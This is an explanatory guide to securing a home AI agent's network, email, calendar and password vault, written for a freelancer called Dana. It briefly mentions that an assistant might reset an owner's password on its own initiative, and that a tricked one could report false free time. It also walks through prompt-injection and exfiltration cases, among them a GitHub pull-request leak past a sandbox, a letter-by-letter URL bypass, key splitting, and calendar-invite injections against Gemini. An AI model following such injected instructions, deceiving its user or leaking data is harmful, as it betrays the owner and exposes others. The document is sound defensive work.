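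Dana only wants the assistant to download skills and updates from the code host, but a site like GitHub also lets anyone with an account publish files. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, tested OpenClaw inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, whose default rules allowed GitHub. Although the sandbox enforced every rule correctly, a malicious project used the attacker's own access token to send OpenClaw's credentials out in a GitHub pull request.

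Pearl works for Lasso, which sells AI security products, and tested an early version that needed some manual setup. NVIDIA replied that the attack fell outside its vulnerability programme and that OpenShell is meant to limit the effects of prompt injection. The reply didn't dispute her result, and Anthropic and Docker warn their customers that allowing github.com can let data out. Dana could leave the code host off the list, download updates on her desktop and copy them into the VM.

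A search engine is safer in one respect. If the assistant searches for Dana's appointment, the search company learns about it, but an attacker can't normally read the company's logs. Any other service on the same domain that fetches pages is a danger. For example, if the company also offers a tool that translates a page at any address, its servers will make the request that Dana's proxy would have refused.

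OpenAI points out a related problem with lists of trusted sites, because a link to a trusted domain can redirect to an attacker's. A proxy like Ghosh's should catch this, since the VM has to open a new connection to follow the redirect, and the proxy checks every connection.

Some assistants search through a tool that runs on the model company's servers. The searches would then leave from those servers, and only the connection to the model company, which Dana has to allow anyway, would pass through her proxy. Houlamy and colleagues switch such tools off by default in their test system because its network policy doesn't cover them.

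### Why NVIDIA calls it mandatory

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, lists three mandatory protections for AI agents: controlling outbound connections, blocking writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking changes to its configuration files. Without outbound control, an attacker who has tricked the assistant can take data immediately. The attacker can also have it open a remote shell, a connection for typing commands directly into the machine. Blocking connections to unknown sites prevents both unless the attacker finds another flaw.

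The team wants the rules enforced below the assistant's own software. That software can inspect a command before running it, but it can't monitor what the resulting program does or which other programs it starts. A network rule outside the VM applies to all of these programs.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of assessments, in which missing outbound controls were a recurring failure. Where strict enough controls existed, the assessment team couldn't connect to the machine directly. They had to do everything by talking to the assistant and restart the session whenever it began to refuse, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. They still often got credentials out, because the assistant could read them and would repeat them in the chat. In Dana's case, strangers can't join the chat, but they can email the assistant and hope for a reply.

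NVIDIA develops OpenShell, so it has an interest in recommending sandboxes, but Lan and colleagues found much the same when they compared defences in 30 runs each. Standing instructions never to obey web content, combined with labels marking it as untrusted, still let 57% of attacks through. A domain allowlist stopped every attack, even though the model tried to send the data each time. The attacker's domain was obviously foreign, so the test covers thefts like the one in the phishing exercise but not leaks through an approved site.

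### The problem of browsing

An assistant that does research can't work from a short list of allowed sites. If Dana asks for a quiet hotel in Leeds, the answer may be on a site that neither she nor the assistant has heard of. Even programming assistants, whose needs are fairly predictable, require long lists. The test system in *Permission Denied* (2026) allows 205 domains, with none added for particular tasks. By Anthropic's reasoning, allowing each of those domains also allows everything its site can do.

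NVIDIA suggests asking the owner about unlisted sites. But NVIDIA and OpenAI both warn that people can pay less attention to requests when they are frequent, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Dana would probably check the first few hotel sites and approve the rest without checking them.

Inspecting requests is one way to permit more sites. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for company systems, gives sandboxes no outside access by default and sends any task that needs the internet through an inspecting proxy and an approval step. Inspection works well when the rule is exact, as with Anthropic's session token, but is much less dependable when it depends on guessing whether text is private. Lan and colleagues got their model to split a key into four-character fragments and send each in a separate request, where the fragment could pass for routine technical data.

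OpenAI avoids that guess by checking whether an address is already public. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records the addresses it finds on the open web. The assistant can open those automatically, but an address the crawler hasn't recorded, such as one with Dana's appointment added to the end, leads to a warning or a refusal.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls this a significant improvement but describes a way around it. An attacker with 36 ordinary public pages can assign one to each letter and digit, then have the assistant spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. This is slow, and repeated letters cause problems if the system caches pages, but a short password might get through. Dana couldn't run a web crawler herself, so she gets this protection only if a supplier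 builds it in.

She can separate browsing from private work herself. One VM would hold the mailbox, the calendar token and the password vault, and have a short allowlist. A second VM would have the open web but no accounts, files or memory of earlier tasks, and she could reset it after each job. Two chat sessions in the same VM wouldn't be enough, because code that one runs could read the other's files.

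This removes the private data from Willison's trifecta where strangers' text is most common. It is also more dependable than telling the model to keep secrets. In tests of such instructions, *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that forbidding disclosure "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% when the instruction listed specific forbidden behaviours instead.

The two VMs still have to exchange some information. A request for "hotels near the fertility clinic in Leeds on Thursday" would give the browsing session the information Dana wanted to protect, whereas a district, a date and a price limit reveal much less. The reply could also contain an injected instruction. Anthropic's engineers suggest that a separate browsing assistant return structured facts instead of raw text, and warn against trusting those facts more because they came from one's own system. A form with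 fields for a hotel's name, price and distance leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions. If one got through, the private VM's allowlist would block most ways of sending data out, but the assistant could still email the data to anyone.

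## What changes when the assistant has its own email and accounts?

Dana's network rules can't stop the assistant from emailing private data, because they have to let it reach its mail provider. The account she connects it to determines how much it could disclose and whose name would be on the message.

She opened a separate email account for the assistant and forwards it the messages it needs. She could instead have given it her own email password and let it log in as her, or kept the password and issued an access token that permits only certain actions in her account.

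### Whose account the assistant uses

| | Logs in as Dana | Limited token to Dana's account | Its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Her whole archive and all new mail | Normally the same, if the token permits reading | Whatever people send or forward to it |
| Sender that recipients see | Dana | Dana, if the token permits sending | The assistant |
| How she cuts it off | Changes her password and signs out every device | Revokes the token | Closes the account or changes its password |
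| What the provider's records show | Dana's login | Requests from a named program | The assistant's login |

*Back to the Future*, by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give AI agents their personal passwords. This makes it hard to establish who did what. If a client's message disappears, the provider's records may not show whether Dana or the assistant deleted it. An assistant with her full login might also be able to change the account's settings, including the password, and lock her out.

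To authorize a token, Dana signs in on the provider's own page, which lists the permissions the program requests. If she agrees, the provider gives the program a token for those permissions, and the assistant never receives her password. She should do this in her desktop's browser, because if she stayed signed in on the VM, the assistant could use that session to bypass the token's limits.

Many tokens work for anyone who presents them, so NIST recommends short-lived ones. But an assistant that checks mail overnight has to renew its token while Dana is asleep. If the renewal key is also in the VM, an attacker can copy that instead.

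Kilo's *How I Claw* describes giving OpenClaw its own GitHub and GitLab accounts under the name ScuttleBot. The assistant proposes changes to a website or a shared project, and its owner reviews them before they take effect. If they shared a login, GitHub or GitLab would record the owner as approving their own work. ScuttleBot has GitLab's maintainer role on some projects, which normally includes the right to accept changes, so the review may depend partly on the assistant waiting for it. Kilo sells hosted OpenClaw, but the arrangement doesn't require its product.

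Separate records show which account acted, but not why. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a purchasing agent that an attacker has taken over. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. Anthropic makes a similar point about prompt injection, where the log of a theft shows only a successful, authorised request. From the log alone, Dana could tell that the assistant sent a message at 3 a.m., but not whether a stranger's email had caused it.

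### Reading, drafting and sending in Gmail

If Dana used Gmail and chose a token, she would have to decide which powers to include. Google lists these scopes among others:

| Gmail scope | Read | Draft | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| metadata | Labels and headers, not the body | No | No | No |
| send | No | No | Yes | No |
| compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
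| modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash |
| Full mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |

An assistant with read access can see what other people have written to Dana. Drafting only puts text in a folder, where she can correct or discard it. Sending affects someone else at once, and she can't reliably take it back. An assistant with only the send scope could write to every client in her name, even though it couldn't open any messages.

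Many owners would like an assistant that drafts replies for them to send, but Google lists no scope that permits drafting without sending. If Dana grants "compose" and tells the assistant never to send, she is relying on the model to obey. For a firmer limit, a program outside the VM would have to hold the token and pass on only requests to create drafts.

The "modify" scope is a useful middle setting for deletion. An assistant that wrongly emptied an inbox could only move the messages to the trash, where the owner would have some time to restore them, whereas full access would let it erase them immediately. A separate scope for settings also deserves caution because it covers filters, which an attacker could use to hide security warnings from the owner.

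The way owners connect an assistant to Gmail can give it more access than they intended. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, any use of IMAP, POP3 or SMTP, the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use, falls under the full-mailbox scope. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the user forum of the automation tool n8n, someone tried to grant read-only access and got an error unless they accepted everything. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail login adds wider scopes, including "modify" and "compose", and suggested creating a custom login. Dana should therefore check the permissions on Google's consent page rather than rely on the tool's own settings.

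### How reading mail becomes control of other accounts

Even a read-only token to Dana's main mailbox would expose her to the password-reset theft that Willison described. Suppose an attacker enters her address on a bookshop's login page and clicks "forgot password". The shop emails her a reset link. If the attacker has tricked the assistant into disclosing new mail, or has stolen its token, they can open the link and choose a new password. They then control the bookshop account and any card stored there, without having changed anything in the mailbox.

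The attacker can repeat this with every service that accepts an email link as proof of identity. Old receipts and newsletters also show the attacker where Dana has accounts. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava says to be most careful with email, account passwords and payment details, and calls email particularly dangerous because of password resets. He has a commercial interest as co-founder of Descope, an identity-security company, but anyone can confirm how resets work by resetting one of their own passwords.

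An assistant could also lock its owner out of an account without any attacker being involved. If it can't log in to a shop, it might treat resetting the password as part of its task and use the reset link sent to the inbox. The owner's old password would then stop working.

Some accounts are harder to take over with mailbox access alone. A bank, for example, will often also require a code from a phone or an app. An assistant limited to the "metadata" scope couldn't read a reset link in the body of a message, but it could read the subject line, where some services put login codes.

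Password resets for Dana's own accounts go to a mailbox the assistant can't read, but she must choose carefully which address to give the services the assistant uses. If the rail-booking account is registered to the assistant's address, anyone who controls that mailbox can reset the rail password and may get access to the stored card. Registering the account to Dana's address gives her control of the reset, but she then has to forward tickets and delay notices to the assistant.

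### One invoice in Dana's setup

Marta, a proofreader, emails Dana an invoice for €180. It arrives in Dana's own mailbox, and she forwards it to the assistant with a note: "Add this to my expenses and remind me a week before it's due."

Dana's email provider sends the assistant a copy of the invoice in a new message, and the original stays in her mailbox. On its next run, the assistant picks out the amount and due date, saves the PDF in the VM, updates a spreadsheet and schedules the reminder. If it writes to Marta for a missing tax number, Marta sees the assistant's address and can tell the question didn't come from Dana's account.

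Forwarded messages often include the earlier emails quoted beneath them, so Dana may have disclosed perhaps three weeks of discussion about a confidential translation along with the invoice. She could have avoided this by deleting the quoted text first or sending only the PDF. Revoking access now won't remove the copies in the assistant's mailbox, the VM and the transcript of that run, and the company that runs the model may have kept one too.

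Forwarding can also make an attack look more trustworthy. If the PDF contains hidden instructions, they arrive in a message from Dana, whose requests the assistant is supposed to follow. The assistant should follow her note and treat the attachment as a stranger's text, but models can't reliably separate her instructions from those in the attachment.

A fraudulent invoice could work without hidden instructions if the assistant copied a criminal's account number into the reminder and Dana paid it. But she would have to make the payment herself, because the assistant has no access to her bank. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a draft by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an invoice agent that does have broad access to financial systems. The agent follows injected instructions, alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, all under a shared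 account that obscures who acted.

Dana forwards messages by hand. A rule that forwards everything would save her time but would give the assistant a copy of every message she receives, including password reset links. A rule that forwards only messages containing the word "invoice" would share less, but a stranger could trigger it by using that word.

### What collects in the assistant's mailbox

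If Dana forwards three messages a week, the assistant's mailbox will contain more than 150 after a year, many with long conversations attached. Clients who have its address will also write to it directly. A break-in would then expose much more of her work than on the first day, even if the account's permissions hadn't changed. She can limit this by having the provider delete old messages automatically, or by deleting each one when the job is done, since the originals are in her own archive.

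Anyone who knows the assistant's address can also attack it by email. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails with hidden prompts that cause a mail-reading agent to download malware. Keeping the address private won't work for long, because every shop and client the assistant writes to will have it. Dana could have the provider reject mail from anyone except herself, the three companies and a few regular clients. That would also block new clients, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over a permitted client's account.

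The assistant's messages can do harm because people come to trust them. After a few months of routine reminders, a client will probably recognise the address. An attacker who controls the assistant could then write that Dana's bank details have changed. Mail services check for forged senders, but this message would pass because it comes from the assistant's real account. A separate address keeps the attacker from writing as Dana, but a client who knows that the assistant works for her may trust the message anyway. She could tell clients that the assistant never sends payment details, and have the mail provider restrict whom it can write to.

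### Opening the account and keeping it separate

Mail providers try to stop programs from creating accounts in bulk, often by requiring puzzles or codes sent by phone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* points out that these systems mainly block automation and weren't designed to recognise an authorised agent. The simplest solution is for Dana to open the account herself. McEachen & Co.'s *How to Set Up OpenClaw on a Dedicated Mac Mini* describes an owner who set up a separate Gmail account and Apple ID for the assistant.

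Providers' terms differ on whether a program may run an account, and a successful sign-up doesn't mean it's allowed. A service could also mistake the assistant for a spammer and lock the mailbox without much warning. Dana should read the terms before clients depend on the address, and keep copies of anything important elsewhere.

If the provider requires a phone number, she will probably use her own. That does little harm as long as verification codes arrive only on her phone. But some messaging programs copy texts to a computer, and if she installs one in the VM, the assistant can read the codes that protect her other accounts.

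A recovery address, which is a second email address used to regain an account after losing the password, can reconnect Dana's accounts to the assistant's without her noticing. She can reasonably use her own address to recover the assistant's mailbox, since that gives the assistant no access to hers. But using the assistant's address as the backup for her main account is dangerous, because anyone who controls the assistant's mailbox may then be able to reset her main password, and from there the passwords of her other accounts. This is possible even though the assistant never had a token to her mailbox, and no setting in the VM would show the connection.

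### A separate party or an extension of its owner?

Dana's assistant has its own email identity, but it logs in to her electricity supplier's portal as Dana because the supplier only gives logins to customers. Many everyday services work this way, which is a practical argument for treating an assistant as an extension of its owner. It can be useful immediately, without waiting for every company to create a new kind of account. Dana also remains responsible for what the assistant does under its own name. If it orders too many potatoes, the grocer will expect her to deal with it.

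Inheriting permissions can also be safer when several people share an assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. If Dana's flatmate joined the chat, an assistant with its own broad rights could use the rail account for either of them. One that inherited the permissions of whoever was asking would refuse the flatmate.

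An assistant that can't be told apart from its owner is hard to trace, restrict or shut out. The Directorate therefore advises developers to make each agent a "distinct principal", a separate party with its own cryptographic keys. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, but ties these to the person or system operating the agent.

The Coalition for Secure AI explains how the two could be combined. An agent has a few rights of its own and borrows others from the person it acts for. When it uses a borrowed right, its token identifies both parties, so the records show that the assistant acted and that Dana authorised it. If the assistant passes part of the job to another agent, that agent's rights can't exceed Dana's and should be narrower. With such a token, the electricity supplier could let the assistant download bills but not change the contract. This is more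 convincing than either approach alone because it keeps the owner responsible without making the assistant's actions look like hers.

Anthropic gives each Cowork VM a session token that provides some of the separation a dedicated account would. The token has fewer permissions than the customer, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the customer's login.

Dana can't arrange this for the supplier's portal, because the supplier would have to support it. Bhargava told Tom's Guide that agents currently use login pages designed for humans, often without the website's operator knowing. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can verify where they came from. The signature identifies the product but doesn't prove what the user authorised.

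Official work is also further along for companies than for individuals. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It focuses on businesses, which can control their own systems, and leaves agents run by individuals for possible later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. NIST acknowledges that consumer cases are harder and expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

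### Applying the official advice at home

The six agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, but much of their advice on least privilege applies to Dana. They also recommend temporary permissions, with credentials that expire when the job is done. Their examples of excessive access include an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

They also warn against checking permissions only at the start. In the purchasing example, the organisation reviewed the agent's access once, when it was installed, and other agents gradually came to trust whatever it did. Dana could set a monthly reminder to check the assistant's mailbox, its forwarding rules and the list of programs connected to her own account, and remove anything the assistant no longer needs. The reminder should go in her own calendar, because someone who took control of the assistant could delete a reminder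 from the assistant's calendar.

Some of the advice is stricter than her setup. The agencies say organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Marta's invoice might meet that standard, but the confidential translation discussed below it wouldn't.

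## What does read-only calendar access allow?

Dana's own calendar is a safer place for that reminder because the assistant can read the calendar but can't change it. However, read-only access can still expose a lot, and strangers can get text into a calendar without permission to edit it.

### Sharing the calendar or issuing a token

Suppose Dana uses Google Calendar and gives the assistant a read-only token for her account. She could instead have shared her calendar with the assistant's own Google account. Google's servers enforce the read-only limit either way, so it holds even if an attacker controls the VM.

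Google keeps a list for each calendar of who can use it and in what role. If Dana gives the assistant's account read-only access to her calendar, the assistant can't change that calendar, even if it has the full password to its own account.

A token works inside Dana's account, so it can reach any calendar she can, within the limits of its scope. The broadest read-only scope Google lists lets a program see and download all of those calendars, which might include her sister's family calendar and a client's project calendar. A narrower scope covers only the calendars she owns. No read-only scope on the list lets her choose a single calendar.

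The two methods also treat private events differently. If Dana marks an event "Private", an account with read access to the shared calendar sees that the event exists but not its details, according to Google. A token that reads events as Dana can normally read those details too, because the marking hides them only from other people.

Sharing therefore usually reveals less. Someone with a work calendar may not be able to share event details with the assistant, because Google lets employers limit people outside the organisation to seeing free/busy times, and the assistant's account would be outside it.

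### What each sharing level permits

Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* lists five levels:

| Sharing level | What the assistant can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| See only free/busy | When Dana is busy, and her time zone | Nothing |
| See event details | Names, times, places and descriptions, with private events shown only as busy | Nothing |
| Make changes (see private events as free/busy) | Details of all other events, and who else has access | Any event that isn't private |
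| Make changes and see event details | Everything, including private events | Any event |
| Make changes and manage sharing | Everything, including private events | Any event, and who else has access; it can also delete the whole calendar |

Google introduced the third level in July for people whose delegates manage their calendars (*New calendar sharing permission level and changes to recurring event visibility*, 2026). Until then, anyone who could edit a calendar could also read its private events.

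Edit access lets an assistant empty the calendar's trash, so it could delete an appointment and then remove the copy Dana would have restored. It also weakens the separation between her identity and the assistant's. Google (2026) announced in March that when a delegate with edit access updates a meeting, the notice goes out in the calendar owner's name. A client could receive a time change that appears to come from Dana, even though she gave the assistant its own email address partly to avoid that.

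The lower access levels can reveal more than their names suggest. If Dana has made her calendar public, that setting overrides a narrower setting for the assistant. According to Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar*, an event marked "Public" shows all its details even to someone with free/busy access. Since July, the visibility setting has applied to the whole series of a recurring event, so Dana can no longer hide just one session of a weekly appointment.

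### A correct calendar can still leak

Read-only access protects the integrity of Dana's calendar but not its confidentiality. Security engineers use "integrity" to mean that nobody changes information without permission, and "confidentiality" to mean that only the right people see it. The assistant can't delete Thursday's appointment or add a fake meeting on Friday, whether through its own error or an attacker's trick, but it can repeat anything it has read, for example in an email.

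This is a made-up week from Dana's calendar:

| Entry | Other details | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00, "Halden merger glossary" | Two guests at a law firm, video link | That a company is planning a merger, who advises it, and perhaps how to join the call |
| Tuesday 18:30, "Choir", every week | Address of a church hall | When her flat is usually empty |
| Wednesday 14:00, "Marta, invoices" | Marta's email address | Whom to imitate in a fraudulent invoice |
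| Thursday 11:20, "Clinic" | Street address in Leeds | Something about her health |
| Thursday to Friday, "Leeds" | Hotel name, and a note with the key-safe code for the cat sitter | That she'll be away overnight, and how to get into her flat |

The title of the Monday entry reveals someone else's secret even without the guest list, and Dana has probably signed an agreement to keep it. The video link may be enough to join the call if the host doesn't check who is waiting to enter. On Wednesday afternoon, a thief could make an invoice to Dana much more convincing by mentioning the call she had with Marta an hour earlier.

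With free/busy access, the thief would see only blocks of time. The thief could still tell that Dana is busy every Tuesday evening, but not that she's at choir or that her flat is empty.

As with forwarded mail, revoking access doesn't remove the copies the assistant already has. Similarly, Google warns employers that if an outside user's phone synced events before the employer restricted sharing, the phone might keep showing the details until someone wipes and resyncs it. Email alerts can create more copies. An account that can see event details can subscribe to notices of new and changed events, and these would collect in the assistant's mailbox.

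Read-only access also doesn't guarantee that the assistant describes the calendar correctly. If Dana has a meeting on Thursday, a tricked assistant could tell her she's free. The meeting would still be on her calendar, so she could catch the mistake by checking it.

### How strangers get text into the calendar

Anyone who knows Dana's email address can send her an invitation, and Google may add it to her calendar before she responds. The sender writes the title and description. When the assistant looks up the week's events, the Gateway passes both to the model along with Dana's request.

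Calendar invitations get around part of the protection that the assistant's separate mailbox provides. The assistant can't open Dana's mailbox to read a stranger's email, but an invitation the stranger sends to her address can appear on her calendar, where the model can read it. The attacker doesn't need to know that the assistant has its own address.

According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, a calendar's owner can have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner responds to the invitation email. Known senders include the owner's contacts, members of the same organisation and people the owner has dealt with before. Google notes that choosing the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the owner's contacts.

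The default setting seems to vary. Grossi (2026) told Brown University staff in *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* that the university had changed its default from everyone to known senders in March 2026 because of a worldwide rise in calendar phishing. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page from the scheduling company Calendly, describes known senders as Google's default. Dana should check her own setting. Changing it affects only new invitations, so she should also delete any suspicious ones already on her calendar.

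If she shares her calendar with the assistant's account, she should also check whether Google is set to let people with permission to view her events see all her invitations, including those not yet on her calendar. With that option on, the assistant could read a stranger's invitation that the stricter setting had kept off her calendar.

In August 2026, Google also began letting users block a sender, which removes that sender's events and invitations. Android Authority's *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker who's always spamming you* (2026) reports that the feature was rolling out to Workspace customers. Blocking helps only after Dana has noticed a sender, and an attacker can use another address.

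### Two attacks through invitations

Researchers have used invitations to take control of Gemini, Google's assistant, which could both read and edit its users' calendars.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked their own accounts with invitations, emails and shared documents. In the calendar attacks, they put malicious instructions in the invitation's title. The title began with text imitating the end of the event list, so the rest looked like a new instruction instead of part of the title. The attack began when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events and its calendar tool returned this title with the others.

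Many of the planted instructions told Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks". Gemini uses a central model that assigns work to separate agents for the calendar, home devices and other services. These agents can't start one another, but the calendar agent's output goes back to the central model. When the user said thanks, the central model followed the planted instruction and started another agent.

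The study describes 14 attack scenarios, most of which the researchers demonstrated on video. Gemini deleted a calendar event, opened the windows in an apartment, switched on a boiler and streamed video of the user over Zoom. In another demonstration, it opened a web address containing the titles of six meetings, and the server at that address recorded them. The study shows that these attacks were possible but doesn't report how often they succeeded.

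Read-only access would have stopped only the attack that deleted or added calendar events. To leak the six titles, Gemini needed permission to read the calendar and a way to open a web address. On the researchers' own scale, deleting events was a medium risk and leaking meeting information was a very high one, so read-only access would have removed the smaller risk and left the larger. (Dana's network rules should refuse an unfamiliar web address, but the assistant could still email the titles to someone.)

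Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter checks on web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests. The researchers estimated that their own proposed defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. They based this estimate on how much skill and equipment an attacker would then need, and didn't test the defences against attacks.

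In January 2026, after those fixes, the security company Miggo reported another attack on Gemini. Miggo put instructions in ordinary language in the description of a calendar invitation, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). The instructions told Gemini to summarise all the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, write the summary in the description of a new event, and then tell the user "it's a free time slot".

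Nothing happened until the user asked a routine question such as "am I free on Saturday?" Gemini then read the relevant events, followed the instructions and gave the harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the instructions got past Google's defences because they looked like a plausible user request. Miggo sells application security and used the case to argue for monitoring AI systems while they run. But Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

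Read-only access would have stopped this theft, because the data left through an event that Gemini had to create. The model could still have read the meetings and given the user a false answer, but the attacker would have needed another way to get the summary out. If the assistant's account had only been able to see event details on a shared calendar, the private meetings would have appeared as busy blocks, so the attacker could have stolen less.

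Edit access can also be used to send data out, as the Miggo attack showed. Strangers can't see Dana's calendar, though they might be able to see a company's. But an assistant with edit access could add an attacker as a guest to an event, and Google would then send the attacker a copy, including any private information in the description. Read-only access therefore helps keep her calendar private as well as protecting it from changes.

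### Scheduling without edit access

Suppose Marta asks for half an hour with Dana next week. The assistant can find a gap in Dana's calendar and suggest Wednesday at 15:00. If Dana agrees, she creates the event herself and invites Marta. This takes her perhaps half a minute, and Marta receives the invitation from Dana's own account.

The assistant can also create an event on its own calendar and invite Dana. Google explains that inviting someone puts a copy of the event on their calendar for them to accept or reject. If Dana lets only known senders put invitations on her calendar, this one will reach her only as an email unless she adds the assistant's address to her contacts.

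When Dana accepts an invitation from the assistant, she gives it control over that event but not over her other events, such as the clinic appointment. As the organiser, the assistant can later move or cancel the meeting, and her copy will normally change too. If a wrong change to a meeting would cause serious problems, Dana should create it herself.

Letting the assistant invite clients directly would save Dana more work, but it would also let an attacker leak her data through calendar invitations, which read-only access had prevented. The attacker could tell the assistant to invite an outside address to an event on its own calendar, with Dana's private appointments in the description. The assistant can already email anyone, so invitations would be a second outgoing channel to control. It would be safer for the assistant to invite only Dana and leave client invitations to her. A rule outside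 the model would have to enforce this limit.

Moving an existing meeting is less convenient. If Dana organised it, the assistant can suggest a new time, but she has to make the change. Ten of these requests a day would probably become annoying, but for a freelancer with a few calls a week, the extra work is small.

An owner who wants the assistant to keep its own schedule can give it a separate calendar to edit. Google has a scope that lets a program create secondary calendars and manage events only on those. *Scope issue Calendar API*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes an attempt to combine this scope with free/busy access to users' existing calendars, which led to a permission error when listing the calendars. It is simpler to let the assistant's account own the extra calendar and share it with Dana.

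### Giving the assistant less to read

Free/busy access is enough to find a time for a call. Cronofy, a scheduling product, offers a connection whose calendar permissions cover only the list of the user's calendars and their free/busy times. An assistant with this access wouldn't receive event titles or descriptions, so instructions hidden there couldn't reach the model. But it also wouldn't know that an appointment was in Leeds, so it couldn't suggest a train there.

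A second method is to give the assistant only some fields of each event, such as its time and town. Google's scopes don't offer this choice, so a program outside the VM would have to hold the token, fetch the events and remove the other fields. Removing descriptions would have blocked Miggo's instructions but not those of Nassi and colleagues, which were in titles. A stricter program could replace each title with a label from a fixed list, such as "client call" or "travel", and withhold every event that someone else created until Dana approves it. She would have to write or install this program and keep it working.

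She could more easily create a second calendar and share only that one in full. She could add trips, deadlines and client calls under short names, and leave out the clinic and the key-safe code. Invitations sent to her normally go to her main calendar, so a stranger's text wouldn't reach the second one unless she copied it there. But she would have to keep it up to date, and the assistant might double-book her if she forgot an entry.

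She can prevent the double-booking by also sharing her main calendar at the free/busy level. She has to use sharing for this combination, because a token that can read event details would let the assistant read them on both calendars. The assistant would then see a trip to Leeds on the second calendar and a busy block at 11:20 on Thursday on the main one. It could suggest a train that arrives at 10:40 without learning that the busy block is a clinic appointment.

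## How do separate password vaults limit the damage?

To buy Dana a ticket for the train that arrives at 10:40, the assistant has to log in to the rail-booking site. It can read the password from a vault, which is an encrypted collection of logins, or have another program enter the password.

### Three logins instead of 200

Suppose Dana's main password manager holds 200 logins, including her email and the three that the assistant uses. If she unlocked it in the VM, an attacker who controlled the VM could copy all 200. A separate vault containing only the assistant's logins would limit the attacker to those three.

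Password resets by email can add to both totals. Suppose 150 of her other 196 accounts allow a reset with only an emailed link, as do 20 old accounts she never saved in the manager.

| What the assistant can open | Logins in the vault | Added through resets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-item vault | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Three-item vault plus Dana's email login | 4 | 170 | 174 |
| Full vault | 200 | 20 | 220 |

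(The last row assumes that the full vault also supplies any one-time codes those accounts require. None of the rows counts the assistant's own mailbox.)

If Dana added her email password to the small vault so that the assistant could look up an old booking, the total would rise from 3 to 174. The zero in the first row is correct only if the assistant's mailbox isn't the recovery address for her main email.

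Reused passwords can also let a thief into accounts outside the small vault. If Dana used her rail password at ten other shops, a thief could try it there and might get into 13 accounts instead of three. Each login in the assistant's vault should therefore have its own random password.

The number of accounts is only a rough measure of the danger. The rail account has a stored payment card, so losing it could do more damage than losing 50 forum logins.

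### How the assistant opens its vault

1Password lets an owner create a service account, which is a login for software, and choose which vaults it can open and what it can do in each. Some OpenClaw users gave their assistants this kind of account. 1Password's *service-account* lists permissions to read, write and share items, with reading as the default.

The assistant only needs permission to read the passwords in its vault. If it could also edit them, it could replace the password for the electricity account with a wrong one. Permission to share them would give an attacker another way to send a login to someone else.

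1Password doesn't let a service account open the owner's built-in Personal vault, so Dana can't expose it by mistake. She also can't change a service account's permissions after creating it, and would have to create a new account instead. But the assistant can read any login she later adds to a vault the account can already open.

Access applies to a whole vault, not to individual logins. If Dana wanted the rail login available only while she was planning a trip, she could put it in a second vault with its own service account.

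### The token has to be stored somewhere

A service account proves its identity with a token. The assistant also works while Dana is asleep, so its software must be able to find the token in the VM.

1Password displays the token once and tells owners not to store it as plain text, but owners often keep it close to the assistant. Jarvy uses a single token file on its server, and Nous Research tells owners of its Hermes assistant to put the token in Hermes's own folder.

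1Password explains that the token contains the keys that decrypt the vault, in an encoding anyone can reverse. According to GitGuardian's *1Password Service Account Token*, owners can't restrict these tokens to particular internet addresses. A thief who copied the token could therefore read the vault from another computer, even after Dana switched off the VM. If she added a fourth login in December, a thief who had stolen the token in October could read that too.

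In the forum thread *Moltbot Agent Secrets & Access Management*, a 1Password customer recommends encrypting the token with a feature of Linux's service manager and giving the assistant a separate vault. Encryption helps if someone steals a copy of the VM's disk without the decryption key, but it doesn't help much against an attacker who controls the running assistant, because the assistant's software has to decrypt the token to use it.

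Dana can give the token an expiry date, in which case she has to install a new one regularly. She can also revoke it, but that doesn't change any passwords the thief has already read.

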